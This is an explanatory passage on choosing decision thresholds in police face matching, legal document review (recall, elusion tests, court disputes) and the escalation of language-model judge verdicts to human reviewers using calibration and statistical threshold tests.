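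The new software separates true and false matches more clearly than Cognitec's. Every true match scored above 3,981 and every false one below 3,052, so the police can set the threshold between those scores without increasing one kind of error to reduce the other. With Cognitec's software, the two sets of scores overlapped, more for some groups than for others.

The inequality returns outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false-positive rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for people over 41. At 7,727, the software found 97.4% of the Asian people in the database but only 92.5% of the Black people. So the claim that the software can be used without significant bias holds only at some thresholds, and a chief who wanted more leads could choose one where it doesn't.

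The perfect range may also be narrower in practice, because blurred photographs will lower the scores of some true matches and a database of many millions will contain more lookalikes than the test did. Even if about 3,900 independent searches produce no false matches, the true rate could be almost 0.08%, which would grow to roughly 8% in a database 100 times as large. The uncertainty is greater here because the searches showed the same 401 people several times and so were not independent. The police should therefore check the range with their own photographs before relying on it.

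One chief constable currently sets the threshold for every force on behalf of the council, balancing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches, as Jones explained in *Police* (March 2026). The Home Office issues no guidance on the choice. Its *Summary* of the Idemia test (2025) says that the first settings for the new system will draw on the laboratory's evidence, but that the police can treat any later national change as operational policy. The council could therefore repeat with the new software what it did in 2024.

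As of March 2026, the police had not yet tested the new system. The inspectorate has since recommended that the Home Office introduce it, with mandatory training, by December 2027. It also wants the council to decide by then what information forces must record about their searches. Those records would give whoever sets the threshold some of the evidence that was missing in 2024.

The government announced legislation in November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor the police and enforce standards. When the government first suggested such a body, Jones wrote in *Police* (2025) that it would deal with problems such as bias in the software. To prevent a repeat of the reversal, the body's standards would have to cover the threshold as well as the software, for example by setting a maximum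 false-positive rate for each group and requiring the police to publish the effect of any change. Until Parliament passes such a law, police chiefs can lower the threshold when their forces complain of too few leads.

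## Relevance thresholds in legal document review

Police chiefs who raised the face-matching threshold could not say how many suspects they had missed as a result. American lawyers face a similar question when software picks out documents for a lawsuit, and they routinely answer it by reading a random sample of the documents the software left out.

In an American civil lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that the other side has properly requested. A large company may hold millions of emails and files, and sorting them is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a Kansas case in which processing 322,524 documents cost about $792,000. Software therefore scores each document for relevance (courts usually say "responsiveness"), and lawyers choose a threshold. They may read every document above it or accept the software's decision,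 but they read few of the documents below it.

The law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one, and sets no maximum error rate. The side that chooses the threshold pays for every extra document its lawyers read, but a missed document mostly harms the other side. The other side therefore often asks for statistics.

### Choosing the score

Older review software learns from documents that lawyers have already marked and typically ranks the rest from 1 to 100. Newer tools use a language model that follows a written description of what is relevant. One such tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, scores documents from 0 to 4. Lawyers mark a random sample by hand, and the software compares their decisions with its own. Users then set the threshold with a slider, as Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics* explains. Borderline documents count as relevant at a threshold of 2 but not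 at 3.

Lawyers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". The elusion rate is the share of documents below the threshold that are relevant. The table shows invented results for a collection of 500,000 documents, based on a sample of 1,000, 100 of which were relevant.

| Threshold | Documents above it | Recall (95% confidence interval) | Precision | Elusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
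| 3 | 55,000 | 75% (65% to 83%) | 68% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 90% (82% to 95%) | 45% | 1.3% |

Moving the slider from 3 to 2 adds 45,000 documents, of which about 7,500 are relevant. The lawyers can't choose a threshold in between, which a scale of 1 to 100 would allow.

Recall excludes files that the software failed to process. These appear in a separate error rate, so a review can have high recall even if thousands of files remain unread. The slider also makes it tempting for lawyers to stop as soon as recall reaches their target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains that using the same sample to decide when to stop and to report the result biases the confidence interval. Lonkar's advice to test a threshold on fresh cases therefore applies here too.

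### Sampling below the threshold

Lawyers can badly overestimate how much of the relevant material they have found. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, in which experienced legal staff searched a collection by keyword. The staff believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%.

Suppose lawyers have read everything above the threshold and found 3,200 relevant documents. Below it lie 80,000 unread documents. The lawyers read 1,500 of these, chosen at random, and find that 15 are relevant, an elusion rate of 1%. If the rest resemble the sample, the software has missed about 800 relevant documents, and the recall is

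3,200 ÷ (3,200 + 800) = 80%

This check is called an elusion test. The elusion rate is the share of unread documents that are relevant, while recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found. An elusion rate of 1% therefore doesn't mean a recall of 99%, as people sometimes assume. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a review of a million documents finds 55,000 relevant ones and misses 45,000 among the 900,000 it discards. The elusion rate is only 5% (45,000 of 900,000), but the recall is 55% (55,000 of 100,000).

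In the first example, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 71% to 88%. It is wide because the estimate of missed documents is based on only 15 relevant documents in the sample, each representing about 53 relevant documents in the unread pile. Another random sample could easily have contained 10 or 20 relevant documents, for an estimated recall of 86% or 75%. If the lawyers read 6,000 documents instead of 1,500 and the elusion rate stayed at 1%, the interval would narrow to between 76% and 84%.

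Many lawyers choose the sample size by habit. JD Supra's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample* describes practitioners who always use a 95% confidence level and a 5% margin of error, whatever their data look like. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that this formula requires a random sample of 385 documents, while a 2% margin requires about 2,400. The margin applies to the share of relevant documents in the pile, not to recall. In the example, 385 documents would contain about four relevant ones, and recall could be anywhere from 60% to 93%.

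A sample must contain about 385 *relevant* documents to estimate recall to within five percentage points, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). If only 2% of a collection is relevant, reviewers would have to read more than 19,000 documents to find that many.

Ahmadia and colleagues show how uncertain a recall estimate can be with a smaller sample. In their example, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant, and the software selects 8,500. A sample of 1,500 from the rest contains ten relevant documents, which implies that the software missed about 3,290 and that recall is 67%. The confidence interval for recall runs from 41% to 83%.

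Part of this uncertainty comes from calculating how many documents the software found by subtracting the missed documents from the 10,000, so any error in the number missed also changes the number found. If lawyers had read all 8,500 selected documents and counted 6,710 relevant ones, the interval would have been about 53% to 80%.

### A sample with no relevant documents

A random sample of *n* documents from the unread pile may contain no relevant ones even though some remain in the pile. The lawyers can then use the earlier shortcut for tests without errors, known as the rule of three, to be 95% confident that the relevant share of the pile is below about 3 ÷ *n*. The rule works because, if the true share is *p*, the chance of finding no relevant documents in the sample is about (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3.

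If none of the 1,500 sampled documents had been relevant, the elusion rate would be below 0.2%, so the software would have missed fewer than 160 relevant documents and recall would be at least 95%. With a sample of 300 and the same result, up to 800 relevant documents could remain, and the lawyers could claim only that recall was at least 80%.

The rule puts an upper limit on the rate, so the number of missed documents still depends on the size of the pile. If the pile held a million documents instead of 80,000, an elusion rate of 0.2% would mean 2,000 missed documents and a recall of 62%. The rule also applies only when the sample contains no relevant documents. A single relevant document raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the lawyers cannot dismiss it as an exception.

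### Which missed documents count

Opposing lawyers often disagree about which missed documents to count when calculating recall. In *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, buyers accused chemical companies of conspiring to raise the prices of ingredients for polyurethane foam. The companies had collected more than 10 million documents. They proposed to narrow these with search terms, use software to review the documents that matched until they had found an estimated 70% of the relevant ones, and then run an elusion test.

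The court appointed a retired judge, James Francis, to advise it on the dispute. Francis (2021), in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, gives an example of why the final test matters. A company estimates from a first sample that 3,000 documents are relevant, and pauses its review after finding 2,100. The elusion test then suggests that another 1,500 relevant documents remain unread. Estimated recall is therefore 58%, so the review has to continue.

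The buyers wanted a broader test, in which experts would read a sample of 5,000 documents without knowing how anyone had classified them. The sample would include two groups that the companies' formula left out, the documents that the companies' reviewers had rejected and the documents that the search terms had removed before the software processed them.

Including these groups can change the result considerably. In the earlier example, suppose the lawyers rejected 6,800 documents above the threshold and were wrong about 5% of them, or 340. Suppose also the search terms had removed 1,000 relevant documents at the start. Recall then falls from 80% to 60%, although the review is the same.

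Francis recommended that the court deny both sides' requests. He found parts of the companies' method unreasonable but thought they should be free to choose a reasonable replacement.

The parties in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) also argued over sample size. The plaintiffs wanted a 98% confidence level with a 2% margin of error, which requires about 3,400 documents by the standard formula. The defendants wanted 95% with a 5% margin, which requires 385. Judge Robert Illman did not set a number. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, he ordered each side to disclose its "end-to-end recall", which covers the whole collection.

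### How much recall is enough

Courts have not settled on a minimum recall. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber* (2026), the FTC, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, asked the court to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), the judge refused because the deadline for Uber's documents was only 11 days away. He did not decide whether 75% was enough.

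Ahmadia and colleagues consider it a misconception that a review is complete at 75% or 80%. They think a major patent case may justify a higher target than a routine employment dispute. They advise lawyers to write down their targets before the review, but suggest that it may be prudent not to commit to specific results in advance. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, whose customers include the companies that must hand over documents. Avoiding such a commitment helps those companies if a review turns out worse than expected, but leaves the other side with less to enforce.

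The two sides should also agree whether a target applies to the estimate or to the lower end of the confidence interval. If it applies to the estimate, an estimated recall of 80% meets a target of 80%, even if the true figure could be 71%. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that someone who relies on the estimate alone may accept a seriously incomplete set of documents. For the lower end to reach 80% in the example, the sample of 1,500 could contain no more than seven relevant documents.

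### Language models in court

Language models have made these arguments more pressing because their output is sometimes the final decision about a document. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 search terms and then used aiR to determine which documents were relevant. People checked only samples of the results. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion rate, the error rate and the number of people doing the checks.

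Judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs' request for the figures in June 2026. The parties' earlier agreement required them only to disclose that they were using review software, which LinkedIn had done. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that the plaintiffs had to identify a specific deficiency before they could see the figures. The plaintiffs pointed to the 204,444 documents under review, but the judge considered that number alone insufficient. They probably could not have made a much stronger case without the elusion rate, which would have shown whether LinkedIn had missed many documents. They could still have challenged the search terms, which LinkedIn had disclosed. The ruling does not bind other courts.

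A week later, Judge Illman approved a very different arrangement in the same district. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, the parties agreed to disclose which language models they used and what instructions they gave the models. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that they would also sample the documents the software excluded, with a 95% confidence level and a 2% margin of error. The elusion rate, which is the share of excluded documents that are actually relevant, was not to exceed 3%. Kelly Twigger, who discusses such rulings on a podcast, said her first thought was that she would never agree to any of this.

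The 3% limit is less strict than it sounds. In the earlier example, it would allow 2,400 missed documents and a recall of 57%. If no more than 3% of a collection were relevant, software could reject every document and still meet the limit. The other side should ask for the recall as well as the elusion rate. Relativity's own *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* recommends a test that reports both.

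Some people doubt that recall and precision are enough, even together. In March 2026, a mock judge at a legal technology conference accepted a language model's review based on these two figures. Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, objected that relying on these familiar numbers was the problem.

### Who supplies the statistics

In a routine case, the review software calculates the rates and confidence intervals. Lawyers can check the recall themselves using the number of relevant documents they found, the number of documents still unread, and the number of relevant documents in the sample. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend hiring an expert in statistics or document review when the stakes justify the cost.

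In the *Diisocyanates* case, Francis heard technical presentations from each side's expert. Courts also appoint neutral specialists in smaller disputes. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent case about neck fans, a court-appointed specialist helped the parties agree on an order that required elusion testing.

Experts have no official standard to apply. Grossman and Cormack (2021) noted in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that no recognised body had set standards for these reviews or certified methods of checking them. Lawyers without an expert therefore depend heavily on their software vendor, or on whatever the other side will accept.

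### People disagree about relevance

All of these calculations assume that the people who read the sample judge it correctly. Relativity warns that its software does not check for human error and advises lawyers to do so themselves. Ahmadia and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of all relevant documents.

Suppose the lawyers who read the 1,500 documents recognised only half of the relevant ones. The sample would really contain 30, the software would have missed about 1,600, and the recall would be 67% instead of 80%. Missing relevant documents in the sample therefore makes a review look better than it is. Marking irrelevant documents as relevant also matters, because nearly all of the sampled documents are irrelevant. If the lawyers wrongly marked just 1% of those as relevant, the errors would account for all 15.

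Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that readers first judge each document without knowing the software's decision. They can then recheck disagreements and keep a record of every change. If the sample comes only from below the threshold, though, the readers can guess that the software rejected everything in it. Mixing in documents from above the threshold avoids this.

The other side may suspect that the reviewers define relevance too narrowly. Uber's reviewers marked only about 10% of the documents they read as relevant, and the FTC doubted their judgment. The judge didn't change the recall target, but he ordered Uber to hand over 300 randomly chosen documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant while training the software. In 2025, a court had let Uber do a similar audit of how lawyers for people suing it had judged their clients' social media posts, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery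 Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

### Important documents count only once

Recall gives every relevant document the same weight. The 800 missed documents might be routine meeting invitations, or they might include the email that would decide the case. In the *Diisocyanates* case, the buyers wanted the parties to consider whether the missed documents were important and contained anything new, instead of relying on recall alone.

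Lawyers can start by reading the 15 relevant documents in the sample to see whether any are important. If one is, the best estimate is that about 53 important documents remain in the unread pile. If none is, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 160.

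## Escalating a language model's judgments to people

LinkedIn let a language model decide which documents were relevant to a lawsuit. Other organisations use language models to judge, for example, which of two summaries is better or whether a chatbot answered a customer's question. A confidence threshold could pick out the verdicts that people should check, but the model usually gives its verdict as text without a confidence score. The operator has to obtain the score separately, and some methods of doing so work much better than others.

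### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. Before writing each one, it calculates a probability for every possible token. If the operator asks for a verdict of A or B, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. In a variant called P(True), the operator shows the model its finished answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of "true". Both methods take little compute, but suppliers do not always reveal the probabilities (*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, 2025).

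The operator can also ask the model to rate its confidence as a percentage. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows a model the question and its full answer, then asks for a number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). This works with any model, but the number is only more text from the same model and may not match its accuracy.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times. Its answers are partly random, so its verdict can change between runs. If eight of ten runs choose A, the confidence in A is 0.8. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and a model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer every time.

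### How well the scores match the results

Researchers often sum up calibration in one number, the calibration error. To compute it, they group cases with similar scores and average the gap between score and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.20 means that the scores differ from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) tested confidence estimates from models that choose the better of two chatbot replies. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 72% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.217 with token probabilities and 0.215 with stated percentages, mainly because the model was overconfident. The stated percentages had an AUC of only 0.55, so they barely separated verdicts that agreed with people from those that didn't. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, the calibration errors were 0.374 and 0.414.

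Newer studies also find that models' confidence scores are poorly calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A threshold on such a score would accept nearly all answers or almost none. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B had a calibration error on school science questions of 0.38 for token probabilities and 0.32 to 0.34 for P(True).

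*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared all three kinds of score for gpt-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement among repeated answers correlated best with correctness, but only weakly (0.31). The correlation was 0.21 for stated percentages and 0.19 for P(True). With only 50 questions, these differences could be due to chance. On 50 competition maths problems, the model gave a usable percentage for only three, and those averaged 92%, although it solved few of the 50 problems.

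Other studies rank the methods differently, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can depend on how researchers measure calibration, even for identical answers. According to *Position* (2026), calibration can also get worse after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes extra training that improves it. For a score that combines repeated answers with stated percentages, the error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar tasks and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones. Even after the extra training, an answer with a score of 0.90 on an unfamiliar task could have a chance of being right that is far from 90%.

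### A panel of simulated annotators

Jung and colleagues developed a confidence score called Simulated Annotators. They collected examples of how five people had chosen between pairs of answers. For each new pair, they asked the model for its verdict five times, each time showing it five choices by one of these people. They then averaged the probabilities the model gave each answer. If the five runs give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.74.

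On the chatbot replies, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and Mistral-7B's from 0.374 to 0.075. Most of GPT-4-turbo's improvement came from averaging over five different prompts rather than from imitating real people, since its error was still only 0.113 when the researchers replaced the people's choices with random ones. The real choices helped more when the model judged summaries, where they reduced the error from 0.079 to 0.039.

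Jung and colleagues used the score in a chain of judges. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, judged each case first. If its confidence was below its threshold, the case went to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo was not confident enough either, the case remained undecided, and an operator could send it to a person.

### Testing thresholds from strict to lenient

To set the thresholds, Jung and colleagues used a test that does not require calibrated scores. For a single judge, it works as follows:

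1. The operator names a tolerable error rate for the verdicts that no person will check, such as 5%, and a level of confidence, such as 95%.
2. People label a random sample of cases, and the model judges the same cases and scores its verdicts.
3. Before looking at the results, the operator lists the thresholds to test, from the strictest to the most lenient.
4. For the strictest threshold, the operator counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them. From these, a standard formula gives an upper bound on the true error rate.
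5. If the bound is at or below 5%, the threshold passes and the operator tests the next one. The first failure ends the test, and the operator uses the last threshold that passed.

The table shows invented results for 500 labelled cases.

| Threshold | Verdicts accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound (95% confidence) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 3.9% | passes |
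| 0.95 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.8% | passes |
| 0.90 | 260 | 9 | 3.5% | 6.0% | fails, so the test stops |
| 0.85 | not tested | | | | |

The operator would use 0.95. The threshold of 0.90 fails even though its observed error rate is below 5%, because a system with a true error rate of almost 6% could, by luck, make only nine errors in 260 verdicts. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 also adds 60 verdicts, of which six (10%) are wrong.

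Excel can calculate the bound. For three errors in 200 verdicts, the formula is =BETA.INV(0.95, 4, 197), where 4 is the number of errors plus one and 197 is the number of correct verdicts.

The operator must stop at the first failure because each additional test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. If the operator tested 20 thresholds and chose freely among those that passed, the chance of choosing a bad one could be well above 5%. The Bonferroni correction would fix this by dividing the 5% among the 20 tests, but the bound for three errors in 200 would then rise to about 5.8%, and the threshold of 0.95 would fail. Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure makes this correction unnecessary. The operator can end up with a threshold that is too lenient only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

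The list should not begin with too strict a threshold. With a 5% limit, a threshold that accepts fewer than 59 verdicts fails even if all of them are correct, and if it came first, testing would end with no threshold approved.

### What the guarantee means

If many operators each drew their own random sample and followed these steps, at least 95% of them would have a true error rate of 5% or less among their accepted verdicts. The rest could exceed the limit without knowing it. The guarantee does not mean that each verdict has a 95% chance of being right, and it does not ensure any particular coverage, the share of cases settled without a person. Jung and colleagues used 90% confidence, which allows up to one failure in ten, and divided this allowance among their three judges.

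The method applies *Learn then Test* (2021), which treats each possible setting of a system as a claim to test on labelled data. The settings need not be thresholds, and the tests are valid in any order the operator fixes in advance. A poor order only makes the testing stop sooner than necessary.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a related method that controls the average error. Suppose a hospital wants to catch 90% of problems and has 200 known ones. The simple rule described earlier would set the threshold at the score of the 180th-ranked problem. Conformal risk control adds one imaginary missed case as a safety margin, which moves the threshold to the score of the 181st. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the guarantee is an average over possible samples and new cases. A hospital with an unlucky sample may therefore miss more than 10% of problems.

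Conformal risk control also needs an error measure that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The share of missed cases meets this requirement, because lowering a risk threshold never creates a new miss. The error rate among accepted verdicts may not, since a stricter threshold can remove more correct verdicts than wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that the guarantee can fail badly when the requirement isn't met. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to measures that can move in both directions, and *SCOPE* (2026) adapts conformal methods to models that choose between two answers.

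### Agreement and coverage in the experiments

Jung and colleagues tested the chain on summaries of online posts and on chatbot replies. They set the thresholds with 500 labelled cases, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits. The table, from the conference submission of *Trust or Escalate* (2025), shows the average results for each target.

| Target agreement with people | Replies: agreement | Replies: coverage | Summaries: agreement | Summaries: coverage |
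|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75.2% | 99.9% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 80% | 81.7% | 79.1% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| 85% | 86.2% | 63.2% | 86.1% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 48.1% | 90.9% | 55.7% |
| 95% | not reported | not reported | 95.6% | 28.9% |

GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with people on about 78% of the replies. The chain reached 90% agreement, but it left more than half of the cases undecided. With an error limit of 5%, people would have had to judge 71% of the summaries.

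Simpler ways of setting the threshold covered more cases or took less work but usually missed the target. For summaries with a target of 90%, treating GPT-4-turbo's score as a probability and setting the threshold at 0.90 covered 89.6% of cases but met the target in 42% of runs. For replies with a target of 85%, the same approach met the target in 0.1% of runs. Choosing the most lenient threshold with an acceptable observed error rate, as many managers would, met the target about half the time with GPT-4-turbo. The full method met it in about 91% of runs on both tasks, close to the promised 90%.

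Using five prompts per judge instead of one added little coverage for the extra cost. With a target of 85% for replies, the five-prompt chain settled 63.2% of the cases and cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every case. With one prompt per judge, the chain settled 60.9% and cost about a third less than GPT-4-turbo.

The undecided cases were also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments on each of 600 pairs of replies. On average, 90% of people agreed with the majority in the cases the models settled, compared with 82% in the undecided cases. If an operator sends each undecided case to one reviewer, that reviewer may disagree with the majority almost one time in five.

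A second model does not always correct the first. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which three inexpensive models repeated nearly all of the most confident errors of a judge called JEV. Using JEV first and the other models for uncertain cases saved money but was barely more accurate than using the best single judge. A threshold sends on only uncertain verdicts, so it would not have sent these errors to a person either.

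### A re-test with other models

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, repeated the experiment with newer judges, including Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B. They tested two chains of models on four datasets, with a target of 85% agreement and the same 90% confidence. Jung and colleagues' method met the target in 37% to 91% of runs, and reached the promised 90% in only two of the eight combinations. A score that Jin and colleagues trained for each task did better in all eight but also reached 90% in only two.

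Jin and colleagues blame scores that do not rise steadily with human agreement. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) also treats a steady rise as a requirement, and restores it by narrowing several candidate answers to a shortlist. But by the reasoning in *Learn then Test*, uneven scores should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee, so something else may have gone wrong. Some runs may have fallen just short of 85% by chance in the test cases, though this is unlikely to explain a success rate of 37%. The software may also have continued past an early failure, perhaps at a very strict threshold that accepted few cases.

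Whatever the cause, an operator should not rely on the proof alone. Checking the chosen threshold once on fresh labelled cases would reveal a failure of this size.

### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled sample. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by setting the thresholds on replies from some chatbots and applying them to replies from others. With a target of 90%, the method still succeeded in 91% of the runs, but average coverage was 32%, compared with 48% in the main experiment. Both groups of replies came from the same collection, so a larger change, such as from chatbot replies to medical advice, could reduce performance more.

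An acceptable average error rate can also hide a group with many errors. Suppose a model sorts customer messages, and 90% of its accepted verdicts are on English messages, with an error rate of 2%. The other 10% are on messages in other languages, with an error rate of 20%. The average is 3.8%, within a 5% limit. If the second group grows to 20% of accepted verdicts, the average rises to 5.6% and exceeds the limit, even though the model hasn't changed. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026), which applies the same kind of test to saving memory in language models, warns that its guarantee does not cover individual tasks or a different mix of tasks. An operator can test each group separately, but each group then needs its own labelled sample.

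A new version of the model can change both the verdicts and the scores, so the old test no longer applies. For this reason, *When to Forget* (2026), a study of how AI agents should discard old information, gives its guarantee separately for each underlying model. An operator who uses a model over the internet should fix the version if the supplier allows it, and repeat the test before switching to another version.

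Labeling mistakes can make a threshold look worse or better than it is. If the people who label the sample mark one in 50 correct verdicts as wrong, they count about four extra errors among the 200 verdicts accepted at 0.95. The bound rises to about 6.5%, and a good threshold fails. If they see the model's verdict first and tend to agree with it, they miss real errors, and a bad threshold may pass.

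The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* concerns agreement with people, and even careful human labels may not reflect which answer is right. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who "Nicola Tesla" was. One reply calls Tesla a great electrical engineer. The other is longer but refers to Tesla, a man, as "she". All the annotators preferred the longer reply, and so did Mistral-7B, so the model's verdict counted as correct.

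The formula also assumes that the labelled cases are independent. In the data for *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), each problem had almost five answers on average, and a model that got one wrong was likely to get others wrong too. By a standard rough correction, 200 of these answers count as about 75 independent ones. Three errors in 200 then become about one in 75, which gives a bound of about 6%, so a threshold that had passed with those three errors would fail. When the researchers kept only one answer per problem, their best testing order approved a policy in only 23 of 300 trials at their main error limit. At a limit of 0.5%, no testing order approved a policy in any trial.

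### Accuracy and coverage in a detector of machine-written reviews

*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) used a confidence threshold without such a test. Its software decides whether a peer review (a report assessing another researcher's paper) was written by a person, written by a person and polished by a language model, or written entirely by a model. It does this by comparing the points in the review with those in machine-written reviews of the same paper.

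At a threshold of 0.80, the software decided 79% of the reviews with an accuracy of 94.7% and left the other 21% for people. Its published error rates imply an accuracy of about 88% without a threshold. Out of every 100 reviews, the 21 sent to people would therefore include about eight of the 12 that the software got wrong, and about four errors would remain among the 79 that nobody checked.

Duarte and colleagues call the scores well calibrated because confidence averaged 0.91 for correct decisions and 0.72 for wrong ones. This difference shows that the score helps separate right from wrong decisions, but not that a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of being right.

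The detector also identified fewer machine-written reviews, 67% instead of 91%, when they came from models that were not in its training data. It mostly classified the rest as human reviews that a model had polished. When it labelled a review as machine-written, it was right 97% of the time. A conference that worries most about false accusations might accept this, but it could not assume that the accuracy of 94.7% would hold as reviewers adopt new models.

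### What the user still has to decide

A user of the threshold test does not have to calibrate the scores or say how many false alerts one missed case is worth. Software can calculate the threshold, but the user still needs to choose an error limit, a sample and a time to repeat the test. The software cannot check whether those choices make sense.

The error limit determines how many cases people must review. In the example with 500 labelled cases, a threshold of 0.95 accepts 40% of the model's verdicts. With 10,000 cases a month, the model would decide 4,000 and people would review the other 6,000. If the guarantee holds, up to 200 of the accepted verdicts would be wrong. A team that can review only 2,000 cases a month would have to relax the limit, find a better model or hire more reviewers. A user who sees only "95% confidence" may not realise that this choice exists.

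A limit on the average error rate can also accept verdicts that are worth reviewing. If the user raised the limit to 10%, the threshold of 0.90 would meet it. But the 60 verdicts this threshold adds are wrong 10% of the time, and with the inspection plant's costs, a review is worthwhile whenever the risk of an error is above 2.8%, so those 60 cases should still go to people. The user would notice this only by looking at the cases each lower threshold adds, as well as the total.

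Choosing a sample takes more knowledge of the work than of statistics. A customer-service manager may know that complaints increase in January or that a new product has brought in messages in Spanish. The manager also has to understand that a sample from November will not cover those changes. Someone without statistical training could easily label the 500 most recent cases, or the 500 easiest to find, and get a guarantee about the wrong cases.

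Operators should repeat the test when the model, the instructions or the kind of case changes. If labelling a case takes two minutes, each test with 500 cases takes almost 17 hours, so operators will be tempted to put it off. Testing very often also has a drawback, because a threshold that is slightly too lenient has up to a 5% chance of passing each test and up to a 46% chance of passing at least one of 12 monthly tests. An operator who keeps testing a rejected threshold until it passes loses the protection that the 5% limit was meant to provide.

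## What a person must understand to set a threshold, and what helps

A person setting a review threshold needs some knowledge of statistics and of the work, and few people have both. The table lists what they must find out, whichever rule they use to pick the threshold.

| What to find out | The question in plain words | Who can usually answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How many of our cases really have the problem? | The operator, from past records |
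| Sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) | How many of the problems will we catch, and how many of our alerts will be real? | A statistician, or anyone with a table of counts |
| Meaning of the score | Does a score of 0.80 mean an 80% chance? | The supplier, or somebody who checks the scores of old cases |
| Uncertainty | How different could the result be with another sample? | A statistician or suitable software |
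| Cost of each error | How many false alerts would we accept to catch one more problem? | The people who do the work and the people whom mistakes harm |

Operators often know well what a missed case does to a patient or a customer, which a statistician may not, and they notice patterns that an error rate doesn't reveal. On Italian Wikipedia, software that scores edits for likely damage kept flagging harmless corrections of the word "ha". Halfaker and Geiger (2019) explain in *ORES* that the developers had put words like "ha" and "hahaha" on a list of warning signs because English-speaking vandals often type them into articles. But "ha" is also a form of the Italian verb "to have". Volunteers spotted the pattern within hours by sorting the false alerts by type, and the developers took the word off the Italian list. A statistician who saw only the false-positive rate might have raised the threshold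 instead, which would have let more vandalism through.

### Percentages and natural frequencies

The psychologists Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 24 experienced doctors, including heads of department, the facts about a test for hidden blood in the stool and asked how likely a patient with a positive result was to have bowel cancer. About 0.3% of people have bowel cancer. The test is positive for 50% of the people who have it and for 3% of those who don't. The right answer is about 5%, but the doctors' answers ranged from 1% to 99%, according to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*.

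Another 24 doctors received the same facts expressed as natural frequencies, which are counts that start from one whole group of people. Of 10,000 people, 30 have bowel cancer, and 15 of these test positive. Of the other 9,970, about 300 test positive. So 15 of the roughly 315 people who test positive have cancer. Sixteen of the 24 doctors found the right answer.

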